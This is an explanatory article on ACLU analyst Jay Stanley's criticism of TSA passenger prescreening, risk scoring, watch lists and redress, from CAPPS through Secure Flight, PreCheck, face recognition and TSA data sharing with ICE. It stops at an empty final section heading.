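# Jay Stanley on airline passenger profiling, watch lists and TSA screening technology

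## Who is Jay Stanley, and which airport security systems has he written about?

Jay Stanley is a senior policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which defends constitutional rights in US courts and legislatures. He has commented on airport security since the early 2000s. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and made it responsible for screening airline passengers and their baggage. Much of Stanley's writing on the agency concerns the information it gathers about travelers and how it uses that information to decide who gets a closer search and who may not fly.

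He works in the ACLU's Speech, Privacy, and Technology Project and edits Free Future, its blog on emerging technology. According to the ACLU's current biography, he has written or co-written hundreds of reports, white papers and posts. An earlier ACLU biography lists previous jobs as an analyst at the research firm Forrester, American politics editor of Facts on File's World News Digest and national newswire editor at Medialink, as well as a master's degree in American history from the University of Virginia.

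Airports are only one of Stanley's subjects, and his posts from the summer of 2026 deal mostly with license plate readers, drones and police technology. He was criticizing airport security plans by February 2003, when the Los Angeles Times, in *New Plan to Screen Passengers Defended*, quoted him calling a planned passenger-rating system "a Kafkaesque bureaucratic monster". Twenty years later he was still writing about the TSA, with posts on digital identity cards and handheld chemical detectors.

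### The checks between booking and boarding

A passenger on a US domestic flight goes through four stages of checking. Two of them usually happen before the passenger reaches the airport.

1. At booking, the airline asks for the traveler's full name, date of birth and gender. Someone who has already asked the government to clear up a mistaken match can add a "redress number". American Airlines, on its *TSA Secure Flight* page, tells customers to have these details in the reservation at least 72 hours before the flight.

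2. The airline sends the details to the TSA, whose Secure Flight system compares them with government watch lists. This is prescreening. People on the no-fly list may not board, and people on the selectee list must undergo a closer search. The system also analyzes passenger data for risk and assigns other travelers to expedited, standard or enhanced screening, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transportation Security* (2025). Some travelers get the closer search at random. The airline may not issue a boarding pass until it receives permission for that passenger on that flight, as the travelers' rights group Papers, Please! explains in *Can SFO rein in the feds?* (2026).

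3. At the checkpoint, TSA staff check the traveler's identity document, usually with a machine that reads the document, confirms the reservation and looks up the Secure Flight result. Nguyen McNeill (2025), testifying to Congress for the TSA, counted more than 2,136 of these machines at 247 locations. Many can also photograph the traveler and compare the face with the picture on the document, which is one-to-one face matching. In some lanes for vetted travelers, a service run by US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) compares the live photo with pictures in government databases instead. Travelers could still decline the TSA's face scan in late November 2026, as Miller reported in *You don't have to let TSA scan your face* (2026).

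4. Then comes the search. The traveler walks through a body scanner or metal detector while the carry-on bags pass through an X-ray or computed tomography machine. An alarm can lead to a pat-down. People on the selectee list face a more thorough examination of their bags and sometimes a pat-down or a swab for traces of explosives.

At this last stage, the TSA screened over 906 million passengers and 2.1 billion carry-on bags in 2025, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *TSA Modernization Testimony* (2026).

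On international flights, Secure Flight also compares passenger records with watch lists that CBP compiles. CBP itself vets the passenger manifests of flights entering and leaving the country.

Most of the systems that Stanley has criticized work at the prescreening stage. PreCheck, the TSA's trusted traveler program, also works at this stage, although its members notice it mainly during the search. They pay for a background check in advance and can then use faster lanes and leave laptops and liquids in their bags. The TSA uses face recognition at the identity check, and body scanners and pat-downs at the search. Stanley has also objected to behavior detection, in which TSA officers watch travelers for signs of bad intent. It requires neither a traveler's name nor a machine, so it is not tied to any of these stages. According to the Congressional Research Service, the program employed almost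 3,000 officers at 176 airports and cost about $200 million a year at its height in fiscal year 2012.

### From airline software to Secure Flight

Airlines used to prescreen passengers themselves. Northwest Airlines developed the Computer Assisted Passenger Prescreening System (CAPPS) in 1996, the year TWA Flight 800 crashed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, traces this history in *Passenger Profiling*. The industry saw CAPPS as a stopgap until airports could screen every checked bag for explosives. It ran inside the airlines' reservation computers and used only information that passengers had given the airline. A one-way ticket or a cash payment counted toward selection. The airlines gave extra scrutiny to the checked bags of selected passengers, including some the program picked at random.

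The airlines also checked passengers' names against the no-fly and selectee lists, which the government sent them. Most loaded the lists into their reservation systems, while a few smaller carriers compared names by hand, as Krouse and Elias describe in *Terrorist Watchlist Checks and Air Passenger Prescreening* (2007).

CAPPS II would have moved this work to the government and drawn on far more data. The ACLU's *The Five Problems With CAPPS II* (2003) sets out the procedure as the TSA described it in August 2003. Airlines would collect each passenger's name, address, phone number and date of birth. Commercial data companies would compare these with their own files and return a score for how confident they were in the passenger's identity. The TSA would then check the passenger against government databases, which it did not name, and rate the person as a "high", "low" or "unknown" risk. Passengers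 rated low would get the ordinary search, those rated unknown would get a closer one, and law enforcement would be called for those rated high.

The government abandoned CAPPS II in the summer of 2004 and announced Secure Flight that August. In *The Four Biggest Problems With the "Secure Flight" Airline Security Program* (2005), the ACLU read the plans as keeping the commercial identity check but replacing the risk rating with a watch list check. The government later dropped the commercial check too, and Stanley wrote in *Airline Passenger Profiling* (2011) that the program was reduced to watch list checks alone in 2007. The TSA issued its final rule, *Secure Flight Program* (2008), that October. The same month, in the ACLU's *Secure Flight Re-Engineering Welcomed but Watchlist Problems Remain Unaddressed*, Stanley's colleague Barry Steinhardt welcomed the absence of both commercial background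 checks and risk scores.

In 2006, Stanley used "Secure Flight" to mean an ambitious plan whose final shape nobody knew, but in his later posts he used it to mean a working system for matching names and birth dates.

After an attempted bombing aboard a Northwest Airlines flight in 2009, the Obama administration sped up the installation of body scanners, and the TSA had deployed about 1,065 of them by the end of fiscal year 2024. Face recognition came later, and the ACLU's *News & Commentary about Airport Security* lists a post on TSA tests of it from August 2019. In *Comply To Fly?*, the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that studies harms from AI, dates the start of regular operation to March 2024 and counts more than 250 airports with the technology by mid-2025. The TSA has kept adding to it, and in September 2026 Liang's *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel*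 reported on new biometric gates.

| System | Dates | What it does | Source for dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-fly and selectee lists | No-fly list from 1990, selectee list from November 2001 | Name people who may not board and people who must undergo a closer search | Krouse and Elias |
| CAPPS | From 1996 | Picks passengers for extra checks from booking details | EPIC |
| CAPPS II | Announced 2002, dropped 2004 | Would have checked every flyer's background and assigned a risk score | Stanley |
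| Secure Flight | Announced 2004, covering all passengers by November 2010 | Compares booking data with watch lists | Congressional Research Service |
| Body scanners | Faster deployment after 2009 | Detect objects under clothing | Congressional Research Service |
| PreCheck | Running by 2012 | Gives lighter screening to people who pass a background check | Stanley |
| Face recognition | Tests by 2019, regular operation from March 2024 | Compares a traveler's face with an identity document or stored photos | Algorithmic Justice League |

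### Who a person is and what a person carries

Stanley's arguments depend on a distinction between identity-based and physical security. Identity-based security treats travelers according to who they are, sorting them into the trusted and the suspected, as Papers, Please! puts it in *Why Secure Flight Won't Make Us Safer*. Physical security detects weapons and explosives, for example by X-ray, or makes the aircraft harder to seize, and it works the same way whoever the passenger is. A name check can stop an unarmed passenger who shares a name with a suspect, and it can pass an armed one about whom the government knows nothing.

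In his 2006 backgrounder on watch lists, Stanley called identity-based dragnets "inherently difficult" and a worse use of security money than physical security and targeted terrorism investigations. In *The TSA's First 11 Years* (2012), he credited most of the improvement since 2001 to stronger cockpit doors and passengers' willingness to resist hijackers, neither of which requires the government to know anything about the people on board.

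The distinction between investigating people and searching for objects only partly explains Stanley's views. He favors targeted investigations, which focus on particular people, and he wrote in 2006 that the ACLU did not object in principle to a watch list of genuine terrorists. But he opposes running the whole traveling public through a database to see who looks suspicious. He has also objected to body scanners and pat-downs as intrusive, although they look for objects.

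In practice the TSA mixes the two, using the result of the name check to decide how thoroughly officers search. Many smaller airports have no body scanners, and the Congressional Research Service says the TSA manages that risk largely through background checks under PreCheck. In 2016 the TSA estimated that PreCheck and similar programs saved $110 million a year in screener costs. Giving every passenger the same physical search would mean finding that money elsewhere.

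Face recognition is an identity check, even though it happens at the checkpoint and uses a camera. Matching a traveler's face to a license makes the earlier name check more reliable, because someone using another person's license is easier to catch, but it doesn't reveal what is in a bag.

### Which texts are his

The ACLU fought these programs as an organization, and much of what it published is unsigned. The signed pieces are the 2006 backgrounder, the two posts from 2011 and 2012 mentioned above, another 2012 post, *Muslim Profiling and Behavioral Profiling*, and a recent post by Stanley on the use of face recognition by CBP and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). He also says he wrote the timeline of CAPPS II in a 2006 report.

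The 2003 paper on CAPPS II and the 2005 paper on Secure Flight are unsigned, but there are reasons to connect Stanley with them. In his 2011 post, he referred readers to ACLU pieces on the problems with both programs and said most of those problems would apply equally to the profiling plan then under discussion. The backgrounder he signed in 2006 repeats whole passages of the 2005 paper, including its four demands for a fair way off the watch lists and its closing warning about a "capricious and unpredictable security bureaucracy".

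That is good evidence that he agreed with the papers, but weaker evidence that he wrote them, since colleagues in an advocacy group often reuse each other's text. They share vocabulary too. An unsigned ACLU page on airport security, for example, also contains a complaint about "identity-based security". It is fairest to credit the unsigned papers to the ACLU and treat their argument as one Stanley has endorsed.

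Stanley's colleagues did most of the public speaking and all of the testifying listed on the ACLU's *CAPPS II* index page. Steinhardt, who directed the ACLU's Technology and Liberty Program, testified to Congress on government data mining in May 2003. A few weeks earlier, he had put his name to *Problems With No-Fly List Show Problems With CAPPS II Airline Profiling System* (2003). The page lists one appearance by Stanley, an online chat with *Washington Post* readers in January 2004. Another colleague, Timothy Sparapani, asked the Senate to end Secure Flight and have the TSA screen all bags and cargo for weapons and explosives, in the *Statement of Timothy D. Sparapani*.

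The ACLU of Northern California, not Stanley, brought the lawsuit that forced the government to release hundreds of no-fly records. It sued on behalf of two San Francisco peace activists, and the government paid $200,000 in attorneys' fees to settle the case, according to the ACLU's *TSA and FBI Ordered to Pay $200,000 to Settle "No Fly" Lawsuit*. Stanley's backgrounder quotes internal government e-mails that the ACLU obtained through a records request and a lawsuit. When *60 Minutes* reported on the watch lists in October 2006, the ACLU's press release quoted Steinhardt and referred readers to Sparapani's testimony and the backgrounder, but did not name Stanley as the backgrounder's author.

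## Why did he oppose giving travelers a risk score?

Stanley doubted that a government could rate how dangerous each air traveler is fairly, or even usefully. In his 2011 post, he wrote that the attempt "simply introduced too many dilemmas" for a democratic society. In its 2003 paper on CAPPS II, the ACLU had objected that the scoring would be secret, would not stop terrorists, and would spread to new uses, that passengers would have no real appeal, and that minorities would probably fare worse.

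### Two scores

CAPPS II would have given each passenger an identity score and a risk score. Paul Rosenzweig of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, defended the program to Congress in *The Transportation Security Administration's CAPPS II* (2004). He explained that data companies would score each of a passenger's details separately, then combine the results into a single identity score for the TSA.

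The risk score came from government intelligence and law enforcement data. Officials could lower the threshold for a closer search when they expected an attack. Checkpoint staff would see green, yellow or red, but not the reasons for the color.

TSA officials compared the system to a store's credit card check in the Los Angeles Times article that carried Stanley's "Kafkaesque" remark. They said it would give a signal, not build a dossier. Rosenzweig thought it odd to accept such a check when applying for a card but call it a horrific intrusion at an airport. The comparison works for the identity score, since a bank also wants to know whether customers are who they claim to be, but not for the risk score, which was a guess about what a passenger might do, based on files the passenger could not see.

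### Secrecy, appeals and unequal treatment

TSA officials promised not to use medical or financial data. But the agency had exempted itself from publishing the sources behind the risk score, so, as the ACLU pointed out, it could start using such data without telling anyone. Passengers could contest only the details the airlines had passed along, which were the least likely to be the problem.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress and is now called the Government Accountability Office, found more obstacles in *Aviation Security* (2004). The TSA had no authority to correct mistakes in other agencies' databases or in commercial ones. It also planned to delete most passengers' data soon after the trip, so someone who complained late might find nothing left to review. Running the data again might not help, because the scoring formulas would keep changing.

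Asa Hutchinson, an undersecretary at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the TSA's parent department, told PBS NewsHour that wrongly flagged citizens would have a means of redress. Rosenzweig expected the TSA to keep that promise and saw no reason to reject a plan because part of it was unfinished. He wanted flagged people to learn the basis for the decision and challenge it before a neutral arbiter. The ACLU demanded something similar for watch lists a year later. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether the government should build the system before a fair appeal process was in place.

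The ACLU argued that the scores could discriminate even if no one intended it. African Americans and Hispanics move more often than non-Hispanic whites, so commercial files are more likely to hold an old address for them. A mismatch would lower the identity score and could lead to a closer search. Stanley raised the same problem in 2011 about an early TSA idea of measuring how far a person was "rooted in their community". Rosenzweig argued that better data would reduce the temptation for screeners to rely on race, religion or national origin. He may have been right, but the ACLU noted that the plan had no way to measure whether the scores themselves discriminated.

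### One mistake in a thousand

The ACLU calculated that CAPPS II could make one million mistakes a year even if it were right 99.9% of the time, which the ACLU considered unrealistically good. This figure assumed one billion passenger trips a year, the high end of estimates. The ACLU also estimated that the mistakes would affect 100,000 people, or 0.1% of the 100 million Americans who flew each year.

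Both figures can be right only if the same 100,000 travelers are wrongly flagged on every one of their ten trips. If each trip instead had an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, a traveler's chance of at least one in ten trips would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or just under 1%. About 995,000 people would then be wrongly flagged, nearly all of them only once.

Errors caused by a common name or an outdated address tend to repeat. TSA officials expected this, since they discussed an "alert list" for passengers who kept getting flagged because they shared a name with a suspect. Getting on the list would have required an extensive background check.

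Finding an attacker among the flagged passengers would be harder still. Suppose that 100 of the 100 million flyers were planning an attack and the system flagged them all. It would also flag about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in 1,000 would be an attacker. Rosenzweig cited a government estimate of 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives in the United States, which may have included fundraisers. Even if all of them flew and were flagged, they would make up only one in 21 of the people flagged. Rosenzweig said that 95 percent false positives in testing might be reason enough to reject CAPPS II. If he meant the share of flags that were wrong, the system would reach that level even under these very generous assumptions.

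He answered this kind of arithmetic by arguing that researchers could combine enough variables to cut the false positives substantially. He also argued that missing an attacker, who could commit mass murder, is far worse than a false alarm, which usually leads to an extra search. He would accept 1,000 false alarms for a 50 percent chance of preventing the next attack.

Defenders could also point out that CAPPS II was expected to reduce extra screening, which the ACLU's paper left out. The TSA estimated that the older CAPPS was sending about 15 percent of passengers for extra screening, and it expected CAPPS II to cut that to between 1 and 3 percent. At two million passengers a day, extra searches would fall from 300,000 to at most 60,000. Rosenzweig told Congress about a federal judge whose dirty laundry TSA staff had displayed in public during a routine search. He was sure she would gladly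 have given up a little electronic privacy to avoid it.

This is a good argument for a yellow score, which meant a search, but a weaker one for a red score, which brought in the police. Rosenzweig recognized this and wanted a senior official to approve every red designation. The expected drop in searches was also untested. The TSA had tried its search tools on 32 simulated passenger records, made from itineraries that staff and contractors volunteered, and had no measure of how many dangerous passengers the system would miss.

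The best evidence for computer selection is that CAPPS, the old system, reportedly flagged nine of the 19 hijackers on September 11, 2001, though under the rules at the time a flag led only to an inspection of the passenger's checked bags. This suggests that selection can pick out some attackers, and that it could do so from booking details without a background check on everyone who flies.

### The borrowed identity

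A terrorist could evade the system by using a stolen identity. The ACLU described an attacker who buys an innocent person's name, address, phone number and date of birth, then gets a driver's license with those details and the attacker's own photograph. CAPPS II would confirm that the innocent person exists and has a clean record, so the attacker would get the ordinary search.

In its 2005 paper on Secure Flight, the ACLU said it had bought these details about staff volunteers in under an hour for less than $50. It also cited government investigators who had used deliberately obvious forgeries to get real driver's licenses.

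TSA officials conceded much of this. They told GAO that CAPPS II would catch invented identities but could not catch every stolen one without a biometric check such as fingerprints or retinal scans. In defense of the system, they argued that an impostor would still have to go through the checkpoint. Rosenzweig also relied on layers of security, but he said identity theft "must be solved" if CAPPS II was "to prove at all useful". The fixes he listed included sending screeners a physical description of the passenger and requiring travelers to carry verified identification.

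In August 2003, the ACLU predicted that people would use this gap to justify demands for a "cradle-to-grave, biometric national identity and tracking system". Within six months, the officials running the program identified its lack of biometrics as a limitation, but they did not ask for a national system. The face matching that the TSA later brought to checkpoints closes part of the gap but falls well short of such a system.

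### How the plan collapsed

Stanley wrote a timeline of the program for the ACLU's 2006 report *The Positive Profiling Problem*, which warned European governments against copying it. In his account, the program was late from the beginning. The TSA promised Congress in May 2002 that testing would start that fall, then promised in February 2003 that it would start in March.

Testing required real passenger records, and public anger made the airlines unwilling to provide them. Delta withdrew its help after activists called for a boycott. In September 2003, news broke that JetBlue had given a government contractor data on 5 million customers, and several lawsuits followed. Hutchinson insisted that the JetBlue transfer had nothing to do with CAPPS II. That same month, Congress barred the TSA from deploying the system until GAO reported that it met eight conditions, including an appeals process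 and proof that it could predict who was a threat.

GAO reported in February 2004 that the TSA had met one of the eight, by setting up an internal oversight board. In his timeline, Stanley says that the agency "failed" the other seven. GAO's wording was milder, and it attributed the gaps partly to the work being at an early stage. DHS complained that it could not move forward without passenger data it had no authority to receive. GAO's findings therefore left open whether CAPPS II would work. Homeland Security Secretary Tom Ridge announced that July that the government was dismantling the system.

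The next scandal concerned its successor. In the fall of 2004, the TSA told the public that it would not receive or store commercial data while testing Secure Flight. According to the DHS Privacy Office's *Secure Flight Report* (2006), the test went quite differently:

- A contractor, EagleForce, took a sample of about 42,000 passenger records and generated up to 20 variations of each name.
- It sent the resulting 240,000 names to three data brokers, which returned 191 million records, many of them duplicates. Some concerned people who were not in the sample at all.
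- It used the purchased data to fill gaps in the passenger records and gave the results to the TSA on CD-ROMs.

The Privacy Office concluded that the TSA had "announced one testing program, but conducted an entirely different one", though it thought the discrepancy was unintentional. In *Aviation Security* (2005), GAO found that the TSA had not made the disclosures the Privacy Act required. The TSA replied that the data had not affected anyone's flight. That was a fair point about harm, but it didn't show that the public could rely on the TSA's privacy notices.

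In July 2005, the head of Secure Flight said the government planned to use commercial databases to look for terrorist sleeper cells among passengers, which reopened the possibility of secret scoring. The TSA suspended the program for an audit in February 2006 and reduced it to watch list checks in 2007.

### Trusted, regular or risky

In February 2011, the *New York Times* reported growing support within the TSA for dividing travelers into three groups: trusted, regular and risky. In a post that day, Stanley listed the choices the government would face under any such plan, including whether to publish the criteria. A terrorist could arrange to meet published criteria, while secret ones might be arbitrary or discriminatory and nobody outside the government could check.

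Rosenzweig had already proposed a compromise in which Congress, and perhaps independent experts, would examine the formulas in classified sessions. That would allow some oversight, but not by the people being scored. Secrecy also doesn't fully prevent people from gaming the system. A terrorist group can send its members on harmless flights, see who gets searched more closely, and use the ones who don't. Rosenzweig proposed keeping some searches random to counter this.

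Stanley also asked how screening would change for the trusted group. If its members faced a lighter search than before, they would hold what he called a "get out of security free" card, which an attacker would try to obtain. If the other groups faced a heavier search, the TSA would have to find the staff and time. He also suspected that the government would never feel it had enough data to judge people.

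With PreCheck, the TSA took the first course, and pressure for more data soon followed. In a post from around the start of 2013, the ACLU objected to a TSA proposal to let private companies analyze how risky applicants were. In *The TSA's PreCheck Program* (2015), Stanley reported that the agency had since proposed adding social media records, location data and purchase histories to the background checks. He had expected proposals of this kind.

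In that post, Stanley mainly argued that a whitelist can turn into a blacklist. If 90 percent of travelers belong to the trusted group, the other 10 percent are in effect suspects, even though nobody has accused them of anything. The TSA had already made members of Congress and federal judges automatically eligible. Stanley accepted that a judge was unlikely to attack an airplane, but he thought the same was true of barbers, pediatricians and almost everyone else. He compared the project to asking every high school principal to list the students most likely to shoot their classmates.

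Defenders of PreCheck stressed that it was voluntary. Stanley responded in *Is the TSA Pressuring Americans Into Submitting to Background Checks?* (2016), when some airport lines lasted for hours and officials were recommending PreCheck as a way to avoid them. He thought the TSA had an incentive to make travel difficult for people who did not enroll, much as airlines have an incentive to make cheap seats uncomfortable. He did not believe that the agency was lengthening the lines on purpose, and he noted the shortage of screeners.

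Searching low-risk travelers less leaves more officers for everyone else, as PreCheck's defenders argue, but only if the TSA can tell who is low-risk. Stanley disputed that it could.

By 2015, Stanley was also writing that Secure Flight labeled passengers as high, low or unknown risk. CAPPS II had used the same categories, which Secure Flight had supposedly dropped. About a year earlier, the ACLU had complained that the TSA was making its own lists of "unknown threats". According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, the agency chose people for these lists partly by using "risk-based targeting scenarios", and the redress process did not cover those people.

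Quiet Skies, which the *Boston Globe* revealed in 2018, was a program of the same type. The TSA used travel patterns and other data to select passengers, and air marshals watched some of them in flight. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem announced in June 2025 that the department was ending the program. Secure Flight still sorts passengers by risk.

### From terrorists to visa overstays

The ACLU predicted in 2003 that CAPPS II would take in more data, spread to places such as train stations and concerts, and serve more purposes. The program's planned purposes were already expanding. In January 2003, it was meant to find foreign terrorists. By August, the TSA had added domestic terrorists and people wanted for violent crimes, and GAO noted that the agency also foresaw looking for people who were in the country illegally or had overstayed their visas. DHS denied that this was an expansion,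 saying that enforcing immigration law was part of its wider mission.

Rosenzweig supported the system but opposed using it to search for drug couriers, fathers who owed child support or people with outstanding warrants. He still dismissed slippery slope arguments as "an appeal to abandoned rationality" and argued that Congress could set a limit and everyone could keep to it.

In May 2025, the TSA signed an agreement to share passenger data with ICE, which enforces immigration law inside the country. The *New York Times* reported the sharing that December. American Oversight (2026), a group that seeks government records, sued the next month, stating that ICE had not previously sought domestic travel data for this purpose. The suit forced the release of the agreement, which American Oversight published in July 2026. The TSA cites the Secure Flight rule as its legal basis in the agreement,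 which allows ICE to keep the data in its own files.

The TSA gave ICE records on more than 31,000 travelers, and ICE made more than 800 arrests from these tips between January 2025 and February 2026, according to internal data described in Reuters' *ICE arrested more than 800 people after tips from US airport security* (2026). Reuters could not determine how many of the arrests took place inside airports. In one early case recorded by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, ICE detained a mother and daughter, who had a removal order, at San Francisco's airport and deported them.

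ABC News' *Federal immigration authorities targeting airports for arrests* (2026) describes a government document that records at least 27 airport arrests under a newer tactic aimed at people who have overstayed their visas. An immigration lawyer said some of those detained had valid work permits and no criminal record. DHS defended the policy, saying people in the country illegally should not be able to fly except to leave it.

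The ACLU was therefore right that the system would acquire new purposes, but this happened some two decades later and didn't require a risk score. ICE needs only names and birth dates to find people on its own lists, and Secure Flight collects both to check travelers against watch lists. The government still had that data after the score was removed in the 2000s. The ACLU came closest to predicting this in its 2005 paper, which warned that nothing guaranteed Secure Flight would remain limited to terrorism.

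Rosenzweig expected Congress to hold the line on how passenger data is used, but even establishing how it is used has been difficult. In January 2026, the TSA's acting head, Ha Nguyen McNeill, told a House committee that the agency did not send the information to ICE but helped ICE "check against information", and that this was within its authority. States Newsroom's *TSA shares passengers' personal information with immigration enforcement, documents show* (2026) pointed out that the agreement contradicts her claim that the TSA did not send the information. In July, the nominee to run the TSA would not commit to giving the Senate details.

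That August, Representative Rashida Tlaib's office announced that she had introduced a bill to stop the sharing (*Rep. Tlaib introduces bill to stop data sharing between TSA and ICE*, 2026). Agents were still detaining travelers at airport gates that fall, and state officials, immigration lawyers and airline workers were protesting (Tubman, *ICE airport arrests spark outrage during busy holiday travel week*, 2026).

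## What did he find wrong with watch lists and the means of getting off them?

Watch lists name particular people whom officials already suspect, unlike risk scores, which rate everyone who flies. In *ACLU Backgrounder on Aviation Watch Lists*, Stanley (2006) accepted lists limited to genuine terrorists, writing that everyone agrees Osama bin Laden should not board a plane. He objected that officials were using this easy case to justify much broader lists, and that innocent people on those lists had almost no way to get off them.

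That October, CBS's *60 Minutes* had found that the lists included dead people, prisoners, the president of Bolivia and 14 of the September 11 hijackers. They also omitted many of the most dangerous suspects, because the government feared their names would leak.

### Why the lists grew

Stanley argued that security workers "have every incentive to add names, and no incentives to clear them". An official can expect blame for leaving out a future attacker but rarely suffers for listing an innocent person, because the harm falls on the traveler.

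He also blamed carelessness and the merging of old lists. In 2003, GAO counted 12 separate watch lists at nine agencies. Only one, at the State Department, covered terrorism alone, while others included gang members and suspected drug traffickers. Stanley expected that merging these inaccurate lists would produce one big inaccurate list.

In 2004, TSA chief David Stone told Congress that the no-fly list had held fewer than 100 names before September 11, 2001, and that the government was adding more every day. Stanley thought Stone was boasting. By 2006, the aviation lists held 119,000 names. That figure includes the selectee list, which did not exist before the attacks, so comparing the two figures overstates the growth of the no-fly list. It also counts names rather than people, and one suspect may have several.

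Stanley argued that long lists harm security as well as liberty, because every false match takes up officers' time and distracts them from the few people who might attack an aircraft. He gave no figures for this, but other critics have since made the same argument. Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez (2023), in *Overdue Scrutiny for Watch Listing and Risk Prediction*, written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warned that agents who get too many alerts grow used to false alarms and may miss a real threat.

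The attempted bombing on Christmas Day 2009 is the best argument for longer lists. Kahan (2017) recounts in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodies?* that the attacker's name was not on the government's main watch list, so nothing stopped him from boarding in Amsterdam. Passengers and crew overpowered him. Hundreds of people could have died because of a missed name, and Stanley gives that risk little weight in his backgrounder.

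But what officials did next fits his account of their incentives. Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez cite a government audit which found that officials added people in bulk because of connections to five countries, without the individual suspicion their own rules required. The near miss in 2009 was a good reason to list that man, but not to list people by country.

### A shared name and a wrong listing

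Senator Edward Kennedy told a Senate hearing in August 2004 that he had struggled to clear his name, and asked how ordinary citizens were supposed to clear theirs. Asa Hutchinson of DHS replied that they could call the TSA's ombudsman. He said the agency would check that the caller was not the person on the list and record the result to prevent further stops.

The TSA's ombudsman process was meant for cases of mistaken identity, and Stanley doubted that it worked even for those. The TSA did not consistently tell people about the ombudsman, and those who found the office had to send a written complaint, which the agency promised to answer only if "circumstances warrant it". Many sent in forms and copies of their documents, heard nothing and kept getting stopped.

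US authorities detained Yusuf Islam, the singer once known as Cat Stevens, after an international flight and expelled him from the country. Stanley used his case to illustrate what happens when officials match the right person but that person denies any link to terrorism. Stanley did not show that the listing was wrong, and he could hardly have done so because the evidence was secret.

In a later, clearer case, a federal judge found in 2014 that the government had put a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford on the no-fly list by mistake. The error had spread through several databases and caused her to lose her visa. The judge ordered the government to remove her from the list.

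Secure Flight's fuller passenger data, especially birth dates, helps people in Kennedy's position. Adults between 20 and 70 have about 18,000 possible birth dates, so someone who shares a suspect's name has roughly a one in 18,000 chance of also sharing the suspect's birth date. This protection depends on the watch list having the right date.

The same data does not help people who were wrongly listed, because officials meant to list them and their details match. It may even hurt them, since a misspelled name is less likely to let them through. Only a review of the reasons for listing them can help.

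Recent complaints suggest that wrong or outdated listings remain a problem. The DHS Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (TRIP) now handles these complaints. US citizens, nationals and permanent residents filed about 20,000 inquiries with TRIP between December 2021 and September 2023, according to GAO figures in HSToday's *GAO: 7 Ways to Check Your Status on the Terrorism Watchlist*. Only 289 concerned the terrorist watch list, and the government removed the person from the list in 88 of those cases. Most of the other inquiries had other causes, such as random selection for a search. People who complain are not a random sample of those listed, so the error rate for the whole list could be much lower or higher.

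### How a name came off in 2006

The government documents that Stanley quoted describe how the TSA removed someone from the no-fly list:

1. The agency that had asked for the listing had to request the removal in writing.
2. It had to give a sufficient justification.
3. The TSA then considered any threat information from other agencies.
4. The TSA decided whether the justification was good enough. It published no criteria for this decision and allowed no appeal.

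The listed person had no part in any of these steps. Even a favorable decision by the original agency might not help. The FBI warned its field offices that names had sometimes stayed on the TSA's lists after the agencies that entered them had found no threat to aviation.

The rules for adding someone were looser. A person was supposed to pose a threat to civil aviation and be identifiable enough for the entry to be useful, but officials treated these criteria as guidelines and allowed exceptions, which the government blacked out before releasing the documents.

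Stanley made four demands:

- **A hearing.** Listed people should be able to contest their listing before a neutral arbiter.
- **The evidence.** They should see the data behind the listing and be able to challenge it. If national security truly required secrecy, the arbiter could examine the material in private.
- **Tight criteria.** The rules should counteract the temptation to add a name just to be safe.
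- **Regular review.** The government should keep reassessing whether each person belongs on the list.

He took the first two from criminal trials because he thought a flying ban amounted to punishment. The comparison is imperfect because a no-fly listing, unlike a trial, concerns what someone might do, and the evidence for that is often thinner and harder to disclose. His exception for secret material partly addresses this problem.

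### What the courts changed

Stanley's colleagues sued over the issue in June 2010 on behalf of 13 US citizens, including four military veterans. One was Abe Mashal, a former Marine and dog trainer in Illinois who lost clients he could not reach by car. TRIP could not tell him whether he was on the list. It answered complaints with a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that the person was listed and did not say whether they could fly. The ACLU said in a 2013 statement, republished by Common Dreams, that the only way to find out was to buy a ticket and go to the airport.

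Judge Anna Brown ruled in August 2013 that the plaintiffs had a constitutionally protected interest in flying abroad. The following June, she held that the redress process violated the Fifth Amendment's due process guarantee and called it "wholly ineffective". That October, the government told Mashal and six others that they were not on the no-fly list, according to Common Dreams' *In First, Government Officially Tells ACLU Clients Their No Fly List Status* (2014).

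The government had argued that telling people whether they were listed would expose national security secrets. This argument has some merit, because a suspect who learns of a listing may realize that investigators are watching, and a terrorist group could find out which of its members are free to travel. The evidence may also come from informants or foreign governments. But an airline already reveals much of the secret when it refuses to let someone board. The argument is stronger for the wider watch list, since people on it may not notice, and for the evidence itself.

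In April 2015, the government announced that it would tell citizens and permanent residents whether they were on the no-fly list, and possibly why. The ACLU complains on its *Kashem et al v. Barr et al* page that the new process still denied its clients meaningful notice, evidence and a hearing. The government told one client only that he had traveled to a particular country in a particular year. The district court upheld the process. In October 2019, the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled against four citizens who, the ACLU noted, had been unable to fly for more than nine years and had never been charged with a crime.

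In *FBI v. Fikre*, the Supreme Court considered the narrower question of whether taking a man off the list ended his lawsuit. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, said the government had listed him without due process and because of his race, national origin and religion. The government took him off the list in 2016 and then argued that he had nothing left to sue about, according to Justia's *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). It promised not to list him again based on "currently available information".

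In March 2024, the justices unanimously decided that this promise was not enough. A defendant who stops the disputed conduct bears a "formidable burden" to show that it will not resume, according to Howe (2024), in *Supreme Court rules No Fly List dispute can go forward*. The government had warned that letting such cases continue might force it to disclose classified information. Justice Neil Gorsuch called the judgment "provisional", as quoted in The Hill's *Supreme Court unanimously rules against government in No Fly List case*, and left the government free to try again to show that the case was moot. The court did not decide whether the listing was lawful or the redress process fair, but its ruling made it harder for the government to end a lawsuit by taking the plaintiff off the list.

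Stanley's demand for a neutral arbiter remains largely unmet. The head of the TSA makes the final decision on TRIP complaints, with advice from the FBI-run center that maintains the watch list, and anyone who disagrees has to sue. Access to evidence has improved only for Americans on the no-fly list. They can ask for an unclassified summary, but the government may withhold it.

Regular review has improved somewhat. Every year, agencies must reassess the Americans they nominated, and the screening center must do so twice a year. The public doesn't know how thorough these checks are. In 2009, auditors found outdated information in 35 percent of watch list records.

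### Size and standards since 2006

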